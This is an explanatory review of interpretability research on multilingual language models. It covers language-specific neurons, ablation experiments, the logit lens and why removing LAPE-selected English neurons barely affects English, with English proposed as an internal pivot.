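# English as a pivot language in large language models: why ablating English-specific neurons may leave English performance intact

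## Background: neurons, ablation and the English exception

A large language model can usually handle many languages, even when most of its training text is in English. In 2024 several research groups began to look for the parts of these models that serve single languages. They found small sets of neurons, often one per cent of the total or less, that are active mainly on text in one language, such as French or Chinese. Switching off a language's neurons usually harms the model's performance seriously in that language and much less in others. English is sometimes an exception. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, found that switching off the English neurons had a negligible effect on performance in English. They suspect this is because English serves as a pivot, a language the model passes through when it works in other languages.

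### From tokens to a prediction

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers. They take a stretch of text and output a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in between. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with several thousand entries in larger models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in LLaMA-2 7B and 80 in LLaMA-2 70B, two Meta models that appear often in this research. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, so the vector for "bank" can reflect an earlier "river". The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by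 a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Each of the two blocks computes a result from the vector it receives and adds it to that vector, so at any depth the vector equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, the term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) preferred to the older "embedding" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream carries results from one layer to the next without processing them. Because the layers' contributions are added together, researchers can remove one small contribution from a layer without changing the rest of that layer. Later layers do receive a changed sum, so their outputs change too. Ferrando and colleagues note that later components sometimes compensate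 for what is missing, which makes it hard to infer a component's role from the effect of removing it.

### The feed-forward neuron

Most of the neurons in this literature sit in the feed-forward blocks. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, write the block used in LLaMA and similar models as

h = (act(xW1) ⊗ xW3)W2

Here x is the vector that enters the block at one position. The matrices W1 and W3 each expand it into a longer vector of hidden units, about 11,000 per layer in LLaMA-2 7B. The non-linear function act is applied to each entry of xW1, and ⊗ multiplies the result by xW3 entry by entry. W2 then maps the product back to the width of the residual stream. This is called a gated block because act(xW1) acts as a gate, scaling each entry of xW3.

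A neuron is one of those hidden units. Written out for neuron j alone, its contribution is

act(xW1)_j × (xW3)_j × (row j of W2)

which is a single number times a fixed direction. The output of the whole block is the sum of these terms over all its neurons. Column j of W1 acts as a pattern detector, and row j of W2 is what the neuron adds to the stream when the pattern is present. By this count LLaMA-2 7B has roughly 352,000 neurons and LLaMA-2 70B about 2.29 million.

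Tang and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, count a neuron as activated on a token when act(xW1)_j exceeds zero. This rule is coarse because it ignores both the size of the activation and the factor (xW3)_j, so a neuron can count as activated while adding almost nothing. In LLaMA-style models, act is the SiLU function, which falls as low as about −0.28 for negative inputs, so a neuron that counts as inactive may still contribute slightly.

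Papers differ in what they count as a neuron. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron as any single row or column of a weight matrix, including those in the attention blocks. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 1.1 billion neurons in a model of 72 billion parameters, hundreds of times as many as Tang and colleagues count in a model of nearly the same size. A figure such as "0.13% of neurons" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the researchers used.

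### Switching a neuron off

The common way to deactivate a neuron is to set its activation to zero, which deletes its term from the sum. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) describes this as zeroing one column of the hidden activations before multiplying by the last matrix. Zhao and colleagues zero weights instead. For a feed-forward neuron this has the same effect, because zeroing its column of W3 or its row of W2 deletes the same term. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still uses the method, applying it at every token position except the first, where transformers tend to put a good deal of attention that is not needed elsewhere.

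A neuron's activation may rarely be zero, though. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can push a model away from the activations it normally produces. Some of the damage then comes from feeding later layers an unfamiliar vector rather than from losing information. Mean ablation instead replaces the activation with its average over a set of texts.

How far the two methods agree depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ran both on units important for grammar and correlated the resulting drops in accuracy. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for Llama, Mistral and three other model families, because their average activations are very close to zero. It was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. This is only partly reassuring about the many language-neuron experiments that set neurons to zero in LLaMA and Mistral models. Researchers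 pick language neurons because they are often positive on one language's text, so their averages on that text may well be further from zero than those of ordinary neurons.

The texts used to compute the average also matter. If a neuron has nearly the same activation on all English text, replacing that activation with its English average changes almost nothing in English. Replacing it with an average over many languages would remove whatever is specific to English.

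Switching off any neurons may do some harm, so researchers usually compare the result with switching off an equal number picked at random. Zhao and colleagues did this with Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA. On summarising French news, Vicuna scored 14.2 when intact, 14.1 without the random neurons and 0.83 without the French ones. If both removals had done equal harm, there would have been no reason to think the chosen neurons had anything to do with French.

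A single random draw is a weak control because neurons differ enormously in importance. When Qin and colleagues masked five neurons in a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters, its perplexity (explained below) on Wikipedia text rose from about 11 to about 1.5 million. A random draw will nearly always miss neurons like these, while a targeted method might happen to include one. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) at least repeats the draw with five random seeds. Random and targeted neurons also tend to come from different layers. Tang and colleagues found language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last layers, whereas a random draw from the whole model comes mostly from the middle layers. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), a study of neurons for word senses, therefore matches the number of neurons in every layer, which we think is the minimum for a fair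 comparison.

### Measuring the damage

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. For each token in the text one takes the probability that the model gave to it, averages the logarithms of those probabilities, flips the sign and exponentiates:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln P(token t | the tokens before it))

where T is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.4. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.16. That is the perplexity of a choice among roughly three equally likely tokens. Now suppose that after an ablation the probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.1. The product falls to 0.000625 and the perplexity rises to about 6.32. One paper might report this as an increase of 3.16, another as an increase of 100%, and Qin and colleagues, who use the base-10 logarithm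 of the ratio, would report 0.30.

Perplexity is safe to compare only within one language. Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, measured the intact LLaMA-2 7B on BBC news articles and got a perplexity of 6.22 for English and 2.34 for Hindi. The Hindi figure is lower not because the model is better at Hindi, but because its vocabulary cuts Hindi words into many small pieces, and the pieces after the first are easy to predict.

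Task accuracy is closer than perplexity to what users care about. Zhang and colleagues gave their models mathematics problems in ten languages and counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the answer was in the right language. The language condition detects drift into another language when a model writes freely, which perplexity can miss because it only measures how probable the model finds each token of a supplied English text. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, with its English neurons switched off, answered in Spanish, French or Russian in a few cases. However, accuracy can miss damage that perplexity detects, since a model can become noticeably worse at predicting text and still solve the same problems.

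### Reading a deactivation matrix

Researchers usually present these experiments as a grid. Each row is a language whose neurons they removed, each column is a language they then tested, and each cell gives the resulting change in perplexity or accuracy. The diagonal cells show how removing a language's neurons affects that same language. If the neurons are language-specific, performance should drop sharply on the diagonal and only slightly elsewhere.

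The table below shows part of Zeng and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2 7B, transposed so that each row is the language whose neurons were removed. The cells show the percentage increase in perplexity. Zeng and colleagues selected neurons whose activity was unusually consistent across texts in one language, compared with the same neuron's behaviour in the other eight languages studied.

| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | English | French | Chinese | Vietnamese |
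|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.8% | **10** | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| French | 3.2% | 3 | **46** | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese | 6.6% | 9 | 10 | **145** | 19 |
| Vietnamese | 16.5% | 37 | 55 | 69 | **1,796** |
| Random | 17.0% | 31 | 46 | 53 | 51 |

French, Chinese and Vietnamese follow the expected pattern. The English row is nearly flat, and removing the English neurons raises English perplexity by 10%, only slightly more than it raises French perplexity. The English set is also larger than the French one, so set size cannot explain why removing the French neurons harms French much more than removing the English neurons harms English.

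Removing the Vietnamese neurons raises English perplexity by 37%, almost four times as much as removing the English neurons, but most of that increase is probably due to the number of neurons removed. The Vietnamese set is more than three times as large as the English set, and removing a random set of about the same size as the Vietnamese one raises English perplexity by 31%. This random set is not a suitable control for the English ablation, because it contains 17% of the neurons and the English ablation removes 4.8%.

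Ten per cent is not negligible, either. Zeng and colleagues also had the damaged model continue three Bible verses in English, and they describe the impact on English as minimal. The model's sentences were still grammatical, but in two of the three cases it repeated one sentence over and over, whereas the intact model continued the creation story.

### Two findings about English

Two results are easily confused. One is that English survives the removal of other languages' neurons, which is shown in the off-diagonal entries of the English column. Zhao and colleagues report a result of this sort. When they switched off language-specific neurons in the early layers, scores on XQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, stayed stable in English but fell by 14% in the other languages. This is not very surprising, since English should be able to do without neurons that serve French and Chinese.

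The other result is that removing the English neurons leaves English performance intact, as shown in a single cell, where the English row meets the English column. This is puzzling because the method identified these neurons by the same rule it used for every other language, and for the other languages the rule picked out neurons the model needed.

However, the sets often differ greatly in size. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found 836 neurons for English and between about 5,000 and 6,150 for each of the other six languages. Ablating the English neurons in that model removes roughly a sixth as many neurons as ablating the French or Chinese ones, which may account for some of the difference in damage.

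## Why training mostly on English could make English an internal pivot

Tang and colleagues found few English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, and they speculate that English needs fewer neurons of its own because it dominates the model. This would make more sense if most of the network already suits English and other languages use it too, needing extra neurons only to convert their input into a form it can process and to convert the result back. Otherwise, one might expect the language with the most training text to take up the most neurons.

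### From unbalanced data to a pivot

Meta trained Llama-2 on two trillion tokens. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) report in *Do Llamas Work in English?* that 89.70% of the text was English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. That is about 690 English tokens for every Chinese one. The model still saw about 3.4 billion German and 2.6 billion Chinese tokens, enough for it to work in both languages.

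Training adjusts the weights to make the next token more probable, averaged over the whole corpus, so when the corpus is mostly English, most of the adjustment improves predictions of English text. The network also has a fixed number of neurons, which limits its room for a separate copy of every skill in every language. For example, learning arithmetic again from Chinese text alone would use up neurons and require many Chinese examples. Connecting Chinese words to the representations that arithmetic already uses should require fewer of both, so training should tend to produce those connections instead. If English text shaped those representations, the model would solve a Chinese problem in something close to English and turn the result into Chinese in its last layers. Several groups have improved a model's results in other languages with a similar step, having it translate the question into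 English before answering.

Only the share of English in the training data is a documented fact. The explanation also assumes that capacity is scarce enough to force languages to share it, which may not be true of large models. Tang and colleagues noticed that language-specific neurons in larger models tend to belong to one language rather than two or more, as one would expect if extra capacity reduced the pressure to share. Another assumption, though a plausible one, is that reuse is more efficient. Pretraining normally mixes languages from the start, although the usual account describes the model as learning English first and adding other languages later.

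The last step is the weakest, because components that all languages share need not be based on English. For example, Chinese and English could use the same arithmetic neurons, which could represent quantities in a format no closer to one language than to the other. Sharing implies an English pivot only if the shared representations lie close to English words. There is some reason to expect this, because nine in ten of the tokens the model must predict are English. A middle-layer vector that converts easily into English words therefore lowers the average error more than one equally far from every language. Researchers can check whether real models have such vectors.

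### The first test, on Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues made the first such check, on the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their tool was the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist described in 2020. It applies the model's output matrix, here called U, early, to the vector h_j that leaves layer j:

P_j(next token = t) = softmax(U h_j)_t

This gives the prediction the model would make if one skipped all the layers after j.

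A predicted token does not always identify a language, since a token such as "an" is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore wrote prompts with one obvious next word and chose words that clearly belong to one language. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations and kept 139, mostly nouns. At each layer they could then compare, for example, the probability of 花 with that of "flower". Few German, French or Russian words meet these conditions, so for these languages they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. They also dropped any word that begins with the same token as its English translation.

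The experiments used three kinds of prompt. A translation prompt gives four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word in the same source language, and stops where the Chinese should follow. A repetition prompt has the same layout with Chinese on both sides, so the model only has to copy. A cloze prompt gives two solved examples, then a sentence that describes something but leaves its name blank for the model to fill in. In the translation prompts, English is neither the source nor the target, so any English that appears in the middle layers is not copied from the prompt or an early version of the answer.

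English did appear. For translation into Chinese, the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter model fall into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens prediction | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. In the first half of the network it is fourteen bits, equivalent to a choice among some 16,000 equally likely tokens out of a vocabulary of 32,000, so the lens gives almost no information there. In layers 41 to 70 it is one to two bits, equivalent to a choice among two to four tokens, so the prediction is confident. When the prompt asks for the Chinese translation of "fleur", that prediction is "flower". Wendler and colleagues also plotted the vectors' paths on a two-dimensional map for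 translation from German. The paths passed through a cluster of English tokens before reaching a cluster of Chinese tokens, so the lens's predictions favoured English words as a group, not only the correct one.

English also came before Chinese on cloze prompts and in the smaller models. Mistral-7B, from a different developer, showed the same pattern. The English phase persisted despite a tenfold increase in parameters, which is slight evidence against limited capacity as the explanation.

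The pattern was weaker when the model only had to copy a word. Chinese rose together with English, and with German, French and Russian words English still came first, though less clearly than in the other tasks. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization explains this. All their Chinese test words are single tokens, against 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones, and the model may pass through English more briefly when a language has whole-word tokens of its own. Their follow-up with Estonian does not fit this explanation well. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet in the copying task Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese had. Another possible explanation is that copying depends less on meaning than translation does.

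### Concepts that lie near English words

Because of their token energy measurements, Wendler and colleagues do not draw the natural conclusion that Llama-2 translates into English, works there and translates back.

The score of a token is the dot product of the middle-layer vector h with that token's row of U. Any part of h at right angles to all the rows adds nothing to any score. Token energy measures how much of h points in directions that do matter:

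E(h)² = (average squared cosine between h and the rows of U) / (average squared cosine between the rows themselves)

An energy of 20% means a ratio of 0.04. By this measure, the vectors in layers 41 to 70 are a twenty-fifth as closely aligned with the token vectors as the token vectors are with one another. Most of each vector seems to hold other things, which could include the context and the language the answer should be in. If the model had written the word "flower" into its residual stream, the vector would probably look more like the token vector for "flower".

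The lens can show almost nothing but English even when the vector barely points towards any word, because a slight lean towards "flower" is enough. Wendler and colleagues do not say this, but it follows from their measurements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the normalised middle-layer vectors have a length of about 90 and the token vectors about 1.5. Multiplied by these lengths, a difference of 0.05 between two cosines becomes a difference of almost 7 between two scores, which the softmax turns into odds of more than 900 to 1.

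Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work in a "concept space". The vector for the concept of a flower lies near all the words that can express it, and nearest to the English one because English made up so much of the training text. The last layers then discard whatever the next token does not require and move the vector to the right word in the right language. On this account, the model's lingua franca is "not English but concepts", but the concepts are biased towards English, so English would be a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

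An internal pivot near English can preserve distinctions that written English loses. French distinguishes "tu" from "vous" and German "du" from "Sie", while English has only "you". A translator working from French to German through written English would lose this distinction, but a vector near "you" can keep it in directions that don't affect the English word.

### What the logit lens leaves out

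The low token energy also limits what the lens can show. Later layers can use the parts of the vector that add nothing to the scores, so those parts could hold a language-neutral representation, or a French one, that the lens would miss. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that the lens treats every vector as a prediction of the next token, so anything the model stores for its attention blocks or for an intermediate calculation enters their analysis as noise. The high entropy of the early layers means only that their vectors do not yet line up with the output vocabulary, and those layers may still carry information about language.

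Another problem for the pivot claim is that the lens can only return tokens, and nearly every word-like token belongs to some language. Even if the model held a language-neutral concept of a flower, the lens would still return "flower", "fleur" or 花. In a vocabulary built largely from English text, often only the English word is a single token. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that remove English's advantage over the correct answer, which is a good reason to trust their Chinese results more than the others.

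One possible remedy is the tuned lens, which first learns a correction for each layer so that its vectors better predict the final output. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because a correction trained to predict the final Chinese word would learn to turn an English-like vector into a Chinese prediction. The English phase would then disappear from the results even if it was real.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the two lenses with a method that does not use the vocabulary. For each layer, they modelled the vectors from texts in each language as a cluster, then calculated which cluster a new vector most probably belongs to. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the plain logit lens gave far more weight to English than the other lens or the cluster method did. The difference was largest in models with moderate multilingual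 ability. Halfway to three-quarters of the way through Llama 3.1, the plain lens still showed a strong English signal, while the cluster method already favoured the language of the question.

English could still be a pivot despite this evidence. The clusters come from text in each language, so the method should detect any trace of the input language in a vector, even if the vector also represents a concept close to an English word. Both readings could be correct. Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot decide between the methods because nobody has an independent record of which language, if any, a vector is in.

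### English tokens, layer by layer

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues drew a bolder conclusion from a simpler measurement. They gave two models queries in languages other than English, decoded the vectors at every layer into tokens and ran a language identifier on each token. They counted tokens that the identifier could not classify reliably separately, as non-words. The proportion of English tokens was low in the first layers, high in the middle layers and low again in the last layers. They took this to mean that the model converts the query into English, solves the task in English while drawing on knowledge in several languages, and then converts the answer back. They then tested this account by deactivating neurons.

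This measurement improves on Wendler and colleagues' prompts by using ordinary queries instead of a hand-picked pair of words, so the English phase is not peculiar to one-word puzzles. But a single token gives a language identifier very little evidence. The non-English start is also hard to interpret, because Llama-2's early predictions were close to uniform, and the top token of a nearly uniform distribution means little. A high proportion of English tokens in the middle layers would appear if the model reasoned in English, but also if it worked with concepts that lay slightly nearer to English words, so the ratios are no reason to prefer Zhao and colleagues' stronger reading.

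### Changing the training mix

If unbalanced data produces the English phase, a model trained on a different mix should have a different centre. Tang and colleagues tested this in 2024 without using the output vocabulary at all. They took questions translated into several languages, represented each question at each layer by a single sentence vector, and calculated the average vector v for every language. To find out how well language k fits around language c, they shifted each sentence from k by the difference between the two averages,

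ĥ_k = h_k − v_k + v_c

and measured how similar the shifted vectors were to the vectors of the same sentences in c. They call the average similarity over all the other languages the dominance of c. In LLaMA-2 70B, English scored clearly higher than every other language. In BLOOM, which its developers trained on a more even mix, several languages scored highly, Chinese and English among them.

This fits the data argument, but the score has a weakness. The shift gives both sentences the same average, v_c. With cosine similarity, the usual choice, the score rises whenever v_c is long compared with the differences between individual sentences, even if the sentences match poorly. A language could therefore appear dominant because its vectors are close together. Where other languages do line up well with English, this shows that English is central but doesn't establish that processing passes through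 it.

Retraining an existing model allows a closer comparison. Chinese Llama is Llama with Chinese tokens added to its vocabulary and further training on Chinese text. When Zhao and colleagues gave it instructions in various languages other than English, Chinese predominated in its layers for all of them. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, although its illustrated example is translation from English into Chinese, where Chinese words are the expected output anyway. The pivot language can apparently change, but the cause is less certain because this version also gained some 20,000 new tokens, which give the lens many more Chinese words to return.

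Trinley and colleagues focused on Aya-23-8B, a model that Cohere trained on a balanced mix of 23 languages. Across 54 translation tasks, its lens readings differed significantly from those of Llama 3.1-8B for most of the 13 languages tested. During translation from English into Chinese, for example, Japanese words gained probability in layers 20 to 27, which hardly happened in Llama. English was still the strongest language inside Aya-23, but it was also the source language in this example, so the example alone is weak evidence that the model uses English as a pivot.

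Bayazit and colleagues avoided this difficulty by leaving English out of both sides of the translation. Llama-2-7B often still gave the English word a fairly high probability. Aya-23-8B did so less often, and Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three, did so least, with the target language rising earlier. This is the best evidence here that the English phase depends on how multilingual a model is. It is not quite evidence about training data, because Bayazit and colleagues ranked the models by how well they answered questions in many languages, and developers do not fully publish their training mixtures. The three models also have different vocabularies.

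*OpenSeal* (2026), a project to build a model for Southeast Asian languages, compared two versions of its model, one trained only on parallel text (passages paired with their translations) and the other on a multilingual mix. On Chinese cloze prompts, both versions went through an English phase around layer 24, which appeared across training checkpoints. English was generally more probable in the parallel-only version. So the amount of text in each language may not be the only factor, and training on translations could also tie the other languages more closely to English.

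### Newer models

The 2024 experiments used Llama-2, which dates from 2023, and models have since become larger and much better at languages other than English. The logit lens requires access to a model's weights, so outside researchers can check for the English phase only in open models. Several newer open models still have it.

*LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) applied the lens to Qwen3-32B as it answered exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. English dominated until about layer 55 of 64, when the language of the question overtook it but did not fully recover. The model answered in the intended language only 45% of the time on these questions, so some of the English in its middle layers probably belonged to answers that were going to be in English. Wendler and colleagues' prompts did not have this problem, because the correct next word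 was always in the target language.

Tamo and colleagues contrast Qwen with BLOOM-7.1B, in which the probability of English stayed below 0.1 at every layer. This is weak evidence that a multilingual model can work without a pivot, because BLOOM answered only 16% of the questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its middle layers may have been doing little to solve the questions. Apertus can do the tasks, so it is the more convincing example of a weak English phase.

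Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, report an English default in the middle layers of Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, a signal for English took effect at layer 16, the content of the sentence at layer 17 and a specific target language other than English at around layer 24. Their main evidence comes from copying activations between prompts, but a logit-lens check on Gemma supported the same order. The English signal did not depend on which sentence the model was translating. This fits poorly with the idea that concepts lie near English words, since that kind of bias toward English should appear together with the concept. Some of the English seen through the logit lens may instead reflect a default output language that later layers override.

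*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Qwen-3 shifts towards English tokens at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking, as one would expect, since those two models were adapted to Japanese. However, the plotted results are for questions written in English, and the lens could not distinguish Japanese from Chinese because the two scripts share many characters.

A result from an audio model is hard to reconcile with a simple English pivot. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-Omni English recordings and questions, then applied the lens to its middle layers. Of the top predictions that were real words, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese. The Chinese words varied with the content of the recordings. For example, the Chinese word for music was the top prediction on 30% of the music clips and 6% of the others. If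 the middle layers used only English, English input should not have produced these words. Fan and colleagues think that the model holds a concept that belongs to no language, and that the lens expresses it with the nearest word, which in this model is often Chinese.

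## Finding language neurons by how often they fire, and switching them off

The logit lens shows which words a middle-layer vector most resembles, but not which neurons the model needs to handle a language. Tang and colleagues looked for those neurons by counting how often each one fires on text in each language. A neuron that fires often on Thai and rarely on other languages is a good candidate for a Thai neuron. Several later studies use or adapt their score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE).

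### How LAPE selects neurons

Tang and colleagues fed base models, which have had no chat training, 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages. For each neuron and each language k, they calculated a firing rate p_k, the share of tokens in that language on which the neuron's activation is above zero.

The next step converts the rates into shares that add up to one:

q_k = p_k / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_L)

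where L is the number of languages. LAPE is the entropy of these shares:

LAPE = −Σ q_k ln q_k

A neuron that fires in only one language has a LAPE of zero. One that fires equally often in all L languages has the highest possible score, ln L, which is 1.95 for seven languages. One that fires equally often in two languages and never in the others scores 0.69. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores.

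Dividing by the sum discards how often a neuron fires overall, so a neuron that almost never fires can score as low as one that fires often. Tang and colleagues therefore also set a threshold at the 95th percentile of all firing rates, taken over every neuron and every language. In LLaMA-2 70B the threshold was 0.515, so a neuron had to fire on more than half of the tokens in at least one language.

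*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the threshold has two uses. The first is to remove neurons that fire rarely in every language. The second is to assign each remaining neuron to every language in which its firing rate reaches the threshold, so one neuron can belong to several languages. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 neurons, but their counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527. That is an average of about one and a half languages per neuron, so the neurons they call language-specific often belong to two languages.

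### A worked example

The table gives made-up firing rates for five neurons in a model tested on four languages. With four languages, the highest possible LAPE is ln 4, or 1.39.

| Neuron | English | French | Chinese | Thai | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai neuron | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Faint neuron | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Three-language neuron | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
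| English-leaning neuron | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.24 |
| Shared neuron | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.38 |

The Thai neuron's rates add up to 0.75. Dividing by that sum gives shares of 0.067 each for English, French and Chinese and 0.8 for Thai. Each of the four shares contributes 0.18 to the entropy, for a total of 0.72 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). If the threshold is 0.45, only the Thai rate exceeds it, so the neuron is labeled Thai. The faint neuron has the same shares and score, but the threshold removes it.

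The shared neuron's rates add up to 2.35, and its shares are 0.30, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.21. Its entropy of 1.38 is almost the maximum, so it will not be among the lowest 1% and LAPE will not label it English, although it fires more on English than on any other language. If the model relies heavily on neurons like this one for English, removing the "English neurons" will leave these shared neurons in place.

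LAPE may not select a neuron even if it strongly prefers English. The English-leaning neuron fires three times as often on English as on any other language, yet it has a higher score than the three-language neuron. To match the Thai neuron's score while firing on 90% of English tokens, it would have to fire on only 7.5% of the tokens in each other language. LAPE therefore finds neurons that fire on one language and rarely on others, which are not necessarily the neurons that matter most for processing that language.

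### Removing the neurons from LLaMA-2 and BLOOM

Tang and colleagues set the activations of each language's neurons to zero and measured the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text published after September 2022, which neither model had seen in training. They compared LAPE with three other ways of choosing 1% of the neurons or weights in LLaMA-2 7B. The first used average activations instead of firing rates. The second trained a separate copy of the model on instructions in each language and looked for weights that changed little for one or two languages and a lot for the others. The third chose at random.

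Only LAPE clearly identified neurons whose removal mainly harmed their own language. Removing neurons chosen by average activation also harmed other languages (removing the Indonesian neurons harmed Spanish, for example), and the other two methods showed no clear pattern by language. The LAPE pattern also appeared in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 and in BLOOM. Chinese and Japanese were a partial exception, because removing either one's neurons also harmed the other. About a quarter of their neurons were the same, probably because the two languages share many written characters.

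Tang and colleagues also had LLaMA-2 70B answer open-ended questions in six languages, with GPT-4 grading the answers from 1 to 10. The intact model scored between 2.9 and 4.3, depending on the language. Removing a language's own neurons lowered its score by 1.4 points on average, while removing another language's neurons lowered it by 0.6. So the damage was less selective than the perplexity results suggest, and it was hardly selective between closely related languages. French answers fell from 4.19 to 2.50 without the French neurons and to 2.57 without the Spanish ones.

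The neurons also influence which language the model writes in. With its Chinese neurons switched off, the model responded to a question written in Simplified Chinese with a mixture of Traditional characters and English phrases. In the opposite experiment, Tang and colleagues raised the activation of a language's neurons to their average for that language. The share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%.

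English is missing from both the graded answers and the activation experiment. It appears in the perplexity heat maps, but Tang and colleagues do not discuss the English cell on the diagonal. Zhang and colleagues say their own finding, that English barely changes, is consistent with Tang and colleagues' results.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer result for LAPE, using Llama 3.1 8B and the same seven languages. Instead of setting the chosen neurons to zero, the study replaced each activation with its average over the other languages. Removing the English neurons this way caused "no measurable damage" to English, on either Wikipedia text or a standard set of translated sentences. The same was true of the English neurons selected by Zhang and colleagues' method. The study's own detection method did find neurons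 that English needs. Removing them raised the average loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47, which multiplies perplexity by more than four. Whether removing English neurons harms English therefore depends at least partly on how researchers choose them.

### How few neurons English gets

The table below lists neuron counts from Tang and colleagues and *Language Arithmetics*. In every model listed, LAPE finds fewer neurons for English than for any other language. *Language Arithmetics* used text from a large web corpus in 21 languages, including six Germanic languages besides English. Each row uses the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons.

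| Model | Study | English neurons | Range for the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | Tang and colleagues | 95 | 582–1,068 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | Tang and colleagues | 836 | 4,980–6,154 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Tang and colleagues | 445 | 551–2,823 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *Language Arithmetics* | 61 | 269–1,492 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | *Language Arithmetics* | 32 | 130–1,153 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | *Language Arithmetics* | 55 | 181–1,636 |
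| Aya Expanse 32B | *Language Arithmetics* | 51 | 235–1,107 |

The gap is smallest in BLOOM, whose training text was 34% English, compared with 90% for LLaMA-2. This fits the idea that a language needs few neurons of its own when it dominates training. But the amount of training text is a poor predictor of the counts for other languages. Vietnamese made up 3% of BLOOM's training text and has 551 neurons, while Chinese made up 18% and has only 653. The Aya Expanse models are also hard to explain this way, because Cohere built them to support 23 languages, yet English still has far fewer neurons than the other languages in both models.

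Loosening the 1% cut-off widens the gap between English and French. When *Language Arithmetics* extended the selection in Llama 3.1 from 1% to 5%, the number of English neurons rose from 61 to 151 and the number of French ones from 269 to 1,786. The low English count therefore doesn't seem to be caused by many English neurons narrowly missing the 1% cut-off.

The position of the English neurons may matter more than their number. Of the 836 that Tang and colleagues found in LLaMA-2 70B, 355 are in the first two layers and 337 are in the last eight. The seventy layers in between have only 144, or about two per layer, compared with some 3,600 for French. These middle layers include layers 41 to 70, where Wendler and colleagues found that the model's predictions favoured English words. Switching off the LAPE neurons for English therefore disables few neurons in the part of the network where an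 English pivot should be, so the experiment is a poor test of whether the model depends on one.

### Sorting neurons by the number of languages

Zhang and colleagues argue that two classes, language-specific and general, are too few, because many neurons fire often in several languages but not in all. LAPE tends to miss these neurons. With ten languages, a neuron that fires equally in nine and never in the tenth scores ln 9, or 2.20, close to the maximum of 2.30. To bring such neurons in, they subtract a term that rewards frequent firing:

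score = LAPE − λ × (highest firing rate in any language)

They again keep the lowest 1% of scores and set a threshold at the top 5% of all firing rates. For each neuron, they count N, the number of languages in which its rate exceeds the threshold. If N is 1, the neuron is language-specific, which is a stricter definition than Tang and colleagues used. If N is between 2 and 9, it is language-related. Neurons that fire often in all ten languages are general.

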